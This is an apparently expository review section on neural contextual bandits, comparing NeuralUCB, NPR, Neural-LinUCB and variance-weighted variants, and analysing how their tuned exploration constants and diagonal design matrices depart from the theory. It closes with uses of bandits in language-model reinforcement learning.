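Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB on synthetic rewards and on classification datasets. Each synthetic problem ran for 10,000 rounds, with four options per round drawn at random from the 20-dimensional unit ball. The expected reward was $10(x\cdot a)^2$, $\cos(3\,x\cdot a)$ or $\|Ax\|^2$, where the entries of $A$ are standard normal, and the noise had standard deviation 1. The theorem assumes expected rewards between 0 and 1, but the third function averages about 18 and the cosine can be negative. The network had width 20 and 420 weights, so it was no longer overparameterised after 420 rounds.

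To turn a classification dataset into a bandit, they made each class an option. With $K$ classes, option $k$ is a vector of $K$ blocks that holds the input in block $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The reward is 1 for the right class and 0 for any other, so regret counts mistakes. These runs lasted 15,000 rounds and used one hidden layer of width 100:

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
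| Covertype | 54 | 7 | 37,900 |
| Magic | 10 | 2 | 2,100 |
| Statlog | 8 | 7 | 5,700 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 784,100 |

For MNIST, the full design matrix $Z$ would take about 2.5 terabytes at four bytes per entry, so Zhou and colleagues kept only its diagonal on all four datasets. As on the synthetic problems, they used a tuned constant for $\gamma$. They tried penalties $\lambda$ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, although the theorem requires $\lambda\ge1$. For each algorithm they reported the best setting, which a learner facing a new problem could not know in advance.

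NeuralUCB had substantially lower regret than the linear method, which failed on nearly every task. It also beat a kernel method with a standard fixed kernel. An ensemble of ten networks trained on resampled data performed nearly as well on some datasets but needed more computation.

Four of the algorithms are the most informative for the theory because they combine two ways of predicting with two ways of exploring. They predicted with either the trained network or ridge regression on the frozen initial gradients, and explored with either the bonus or an occasional random choice. Both algorithms that used a trained network beat both that used frozen gradients. With the trained network, the bonus beat random exploration.

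The trained features therefore mattered more than the bonus. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Zhou and colleagues tried 108 settings for NeuralUCB$_0$, the frozen variant, on the synthetic problems. But its 420 random features only crudely approximate the infinite-width kernel, so a much wider frozen network might have done better. The gap suggests that these networks did not meet the theorem's conditions.

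### Setting γ by the formula

Wenger and colleagues ran the experiment that Zhou and colleagues had left out, with $\gamma$ set to the value given by the theory. They used six classification datasets, networks with two hidden layers, and five random seeds. Their bonus was a linearised Laplace variance, so its gradients were evaluated at the trained weights.

The learner with the theoretical $\gamma$ explored almost all the time and often did no better than random choice. When the bonus is much larger than every prediction, the learner picks the class whose prediction is most uncertain, and with 26 classes this is right about one time in 26. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference.

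The formula explains both results. If $\lambda=1$, $L=3$ and the unspecified constants are 1, the largest term in $\gamma$ after 100 rounds is about $3.3\times10^8$ at width 100 and $2.8\times10^8$ at width 1,024. The term shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}$, so increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by 17%.

The best of the constants 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 was 0.01. This is the smallest value tested, so the optimum could be lower still, and the comparison did not include a greedy learner with $\gamma=0$. The study therefore shows that too much exploration is harmful, but it does not show whether a small bonus is better than none.

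Classification bandits are also an easy test of exploration. A learner that picks a wrong class gets a reward of 0, lowers its prediction for that class and usually moves on to another, even without a bonus. It rarely falls into the two-option trap, where an inferior option keeps giving the reward the learner expects.

Wenger and colleagues also fixed $\gamma$ at 1 and chose the prior scale by marginal likelihood, either during or after training. The tuned constant ranked higher, but the difference in cumulative regret was small. This result is more useful in practice because marginal likelihood needs only the data the learner has already collected. With $\gamma$ at 1, the learner adds one posterior standard deviation to each prediction, far less than a confidence set valid in every round would require.

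### Contexts that seek out weak spots

In the tests so far, the inputs arrived in random order. Deb and colleagues made the order depend on the learner's mistakes. For the first 500 rounds, they drew inputs evenly from all classes. After every 500 rounds, they raised the probability of drawing from the class on which the learner had been least accurate. They ran this test 20 times on each of six classification datasets.

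NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, both with a diagonal $Z$ and tuned settings, gave erratic results that varied widely between runs. The two algorithms that Deb and colleagues proposed, NeuSquareCB and NeuFastCB, were more consistent. NeuSquareCB uses the probability formula based on gaps between predictions, and NeuFastCB uses a variant of it. NeuFastCB had the lowest regret on every dataset.

NeuFastCB predicts losses, which here are 1 minus the reward. If the lowest predicted loss is $\hat y_{\min}$, it picks any other option $a$ with probability

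$$\frac{\hat y_{\min}}{K\hat y_{\min}+\omega(\hat y_a-\hat y_{\min})}.$$

With two classes, predicted losses of 0.01 and 0.90, and $\omega=100$, NeuSquareCB tries the worse class in about 1.1% of rounds and NeuFastCB in about 0.011%. Once a learner is nearly sure of the right class, it gains almost nothing by checking the others, and in these datasets some class always has zero loss. NeuFastCB's advantage might shrink for click rates, where even the best article usually gets no click.

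The experiment does not test the theorems behind either family. Deb and colleagues ran their own algorithms without the random output perturbation that their proof requires, and with ReLU activations, although the proof assumes smooth ones. The theorem for NeuFastCB also excludes outcomes of exactly 0 or 1, which are the only outcomes here. Each algorithm received its own sequence of inputs, because the order depended on its mistakes. An algorithm that does poorly on one class gets more inputs from that class, so the regrets partly measure how evenly each algorithm performs across classes.

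The erratic runs also do not confirm that NeuralUCB has linear regret in the worst case, because the lower bound by Deb and colleagues applies only to its regret guarantee.

### One row per weight

The design matrix has one row and one column for every weight. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards*, measured the computing time this requires on a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, where the matrix is 7,460 by 7,460, or about 56 million entries. Inverting it takes on the order of $4\times10^{11}$ operations. Updating the old inverse after one new observation takes only about $6\times10^7$, but computing the bonus for each option takes roughly as many again. In their tests, training took about the same time for every neural algorithm, but the exploration step made NeuralUCB and NeuralTS much slower. At width 128 the full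 matrix no longer fitted in their graphics memory.

Keeping only the diagonal reduces the memory to one number per weight. However, it discards the information about which weights the data constrain together. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the learner has seen the feature $(1,1)$ nine times. The full matrix has 10 on the diagonal and 9 elsewhere. The unscaled bonuses are:

| Feature | Full matrix | Diagonal only |
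|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, seen nine times | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| $(1,-1)$, never tried | 1.41 | 0.45 |

The diagonal version cannot distinguish the familiar option from the new one.

With many weights, the diagonal approximation can also keep the bonus large for an option that has been observed many times. For example, if a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 7,460 weights, then after 1,000 observations of the same option the true unscaled bonus is 0.03, but the diagonal version gives 0.94, because each weight has received only 1/7,460 of the evidence. A very small $\lambda$ partly compensates, which may be one reason such small penalties worked in the tests of Zhou and colleagues.

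Jia and colleagues found that the harm from using only the matrix's diagonal varies by problem. On both of their synthetic reward functions, the diagonal version had much higher regret than the full matrix. It did little harm on the Shuttle dataset, but the full matrix was much better on Mushroom. The harm depends on how strongly the gradient entries are correlated, which nobody knows before collecting the data.

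Other compressions keep some of the correlations. The Kronecker-factored approximation that Wenger and colleagues used treats each layer separately and stores its block as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing two million numbers instead of $10^{12}$.

Sketching multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix with $q$ rows, and the learner builds a $q\times q$ design matrix from the sketched gradients. With $q=1{,}000$ and suitable scaling, the inner product of two gradients of length 1 typically changes by 0.03 to 0.045. But a sketch has only $q$ directions, so once the learner has seen thousands of different gradients, it can give a new option a small bonus even if the option's full gradient is unlike any it has seen. The reward also may not be linear in the sketched features, so the ridge theorem does not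 automatically apply.

### Exploring by perturbing the rewards

In each round, Jia and colleagues' algorithm, NPR, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every past reward, retrains the network on the noisy rewards, and picks the option with the highest prediction. This means it doesn't need to compute the matrix or a bonus.

In a linear model this produces almost the same exploration as the elliptical bonus. If the added noise has standard deviation $s$, the prediction for a feature $g$ varies with variance

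$$s^2\big(g^\top Z^{-1}g-\lambda\,g^\top Z^{-2}g\big).$$

Suppose the learner has seen $(1,0)$ nine times, with $\lambda=1$. The standard deviation for $(1,0)$ is $0.30\,s$, close to the unscaled bonus of 0.32. For $(0,1)$, the standard deviation is zero because noise in the rewards for one direction cannot change the prediction in an untried direction, but the bonus is 1.

NPR therefore begins by trying every option once, and its theorem assumes that the same $K$ options return in every round. A news site with new readers every day would keep producing gradient directions that the initial trials didn't cover. The required noise also depends on how different the options are. With two options whose gradients have length 1, and $\lambda=1$, the noise must be 1.4 times the ridge radius if the gradients are orthogonal and 10 times if their inner product is 0.99.

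The proof uses the gradients at $\theta_0$ and requires a width that grows as a high power of the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds and four orthogonal options, its regret bound is about 2,100 times the ridge bound, so it is too large to guarantee anything.

NPR nevertheless matched NeuralUCB and NeuralTS with the full matrix on the synthetic problems, where the options came from a fixed pool of 100. It was at least comparable to the best neural method on all six classification datasets, although these datasets present new inputs every round and the theorem does not cover them. Jia and colleagues tuned every algorithm on the first 1,000 rounds and continued with only the best setting for each, which is closer to what a real learner could do than choosing settings by final regret.

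Redrawing the noise does mean retraining on the whole history in each round. Jia and colleagues identify this training step as the remaining bottleneck.

### Exploring in the last layer

Last-layer bonuses avoid the large matrix too. The algorithm Neural-LinUCB, from Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, trains the hidden layers at intervals and runs the linear method on their activations. The authors compared its running time with that of diagonal NeuralUCB, using networks of width 2,000 over 15,000 rounds:

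| Dataset | Neural-LinUCB | NeuralUCB, diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 783 s | 19,028 s |
| Magic | 7,263 s | 18,579 s |
| Covertype | 3,443 s | 11,941 s |

Neural-LinUCB also had significantly lower regret on all three datasets. This may not contradict the finding that last-layer methods understate uncertainty, because NeuralUCB used only the diagonal of its covariance matrix, and Xu and colleagues gave every algorithm the same multiplier of 0.02. Gradient features and activations have different scales, so the same multiplier does not give them the same amount of exploration.

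The theorem for Neural-LinUCB applies to a network that hardly trains. With its constants set to 1, it requires a step size below $10^{-34}$ in this experiment, which used $10^{-5}$. The two-copy construction makes the last hidden activations start at exactly zero, and under the theorem's conditions they stay within about $10^{-20}$ of zero. The activations that made the method work had changed far more than that. A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ also requires a width of at least about $T^3$, or $3\times10^{12}$ for 15,000 rounds.

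Bui, Mallada and Liu (2025), in *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, refine the last-layer method by giving noisier observations less weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the predicted mean is $\hat h$, the variance is at most $\hat h(1-\hat h)$. The algorithm divides each observation's contribution to the design matrix by this bound, with a floor to prevent extreme weights. A click on an article with a predicted rate of 0.5 has variance 0.25, and one at 0.05 has variance 0.0475. With 20 features, the floor is 0.05 and replaces the smaller variance, so the second observation counts five times as much as the first.

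On the quadratic reward from the original tests, with noise that varied from round to round, weighted Neural-LinUCB had a regret below 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. Regret was about 600 higher for unweighted Neural-LinUCB and about 1,200 higher for NeuralUCB. On MNIST, choosing options for 100 rounds took 0.43 seconds with either version of Neural-LinUCB and 6.42 seconds with NeuralUCB.

### What a tuned constant can show

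Low regret with a tuned $\gamma$ is weak evidence that the confidence set is valid, because regret depends only on which option gets the highest score. Suppose two articles have click rates of 0.10 and 0.05, and the learner predicts 0.50 and 0.40, with a bonus of 0.01 for each. It picks the better article, although neither interval contains the true click rate.

The constants that performed best are also too small to be valid radii in any obvious sense. With $\lambda=1$ and features of length 1, $\gamma=0.01$ gives an untried option a bonus of only 0.01, although rewards are 0 or 1. Classification rewards have no noise, so the valid radius reduces to $\sqrt\lambda\,S$. For 10,000 orthogonal inputs, half of them with reward 1, $S$ had to be at least 65. Even in a linear problem, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' simulations had the lowest regret with ellipsoids that usually excluded the true weights.

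The experiments support the shape of the bonus. The best evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who compared full and diagonal matrices on the same problems with the same network, so only the shape of the bonus differed. The full matrix had much lower regret on the synthetic problems. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the bonus outperformed random exploration, which also supports the shape. Neither result depends on $\theta_0$, because both experiments used gradients from trained networks.

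Bui and colleagues come closest to testing the intervals themselves. They checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, 80% intervals contain the reward 80% of the time. On the quadratic problem, their variance-weighted intervals were better calibrated than those of NeuralUCB and unweighted Neural-LinUCB. This doesn't establish that the intervals are valid confidence sets, because calibration is an average and a confidence set has to hold for every option in every round.

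A sharper test would fix $\gamma$ in advance and count how often the true reward of an option the learner did not choose falls outside its interval. Classification datasets make this easy, because the label determines the reward of every option.

### Uses with language models

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers to problems that a program can check. Many of these answers, such as correct guesses, are of little use for training. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats each answer as an option and trains a small network, the scheduler, to choose which answers the language model learns from. In one version the scheduler filters the answers to each question, and in the other it also draws on answers from earlier training steps.

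The system describes each answer by ten numbers instead of gradient features. These include the answer's reward, length and age, and how uncertain the language model was when writing it. The scheduler turns the numbers into a score, and the system usually takes the answers with the highest scores. With a probability that falls over time, it takes the newest answer instead. This exploration does not depend on the scheduler's uncertainty, so the system has no confidence set or elliptical bonus.

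The scheduler's reward is the change in the language model's average score from one batch of questions to the next, with a penalty if the model's answers become too random. The system divides this reward among the chosen answers according to how far each one's score was from the average for its question. The reward is noisy, since the average scores of two batches of 1,000 independent answers, each with a 50% success rate, would differ by about 0.022 through chance alone. The value of an answer also changes as the language model learns, but the standard theory assumes a fixed reward function $h(x)$.

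The paper derives its regret bound for a simplified version that selects one answer per round, whereas the deployed system selects many at once and splits one reward among them. Training with the scheduler improved results on six mathematical benchmarks with three reinforcement learning methods. This is evidence that a small network can learn which answers are useful, but it has little bearing on error bars from linearisation.

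The prompt-selection algorithm by Wang, Lu and colleagues is much closer to the theory. Its bonus and its theorem use the same features, taken from gradients at $\theta_0$, and the only mismatch is that the theorem requires an impractically wide network.

An elliptical bonus can also use a language model's hidden states, the activations it computes while reading a text, as features. This requires no Taylor expansion, and for a state of 4,096 numbers the design matrix has about 17 million entries, or 67 megabytes. If the language model is frozen and the reward is linear in the hidden states, the ridge theorem applies at any width. If reinforcement learning updates the model, the states change, and the matrix mixes features from different versions of the model, as it does in NeuralUCB.
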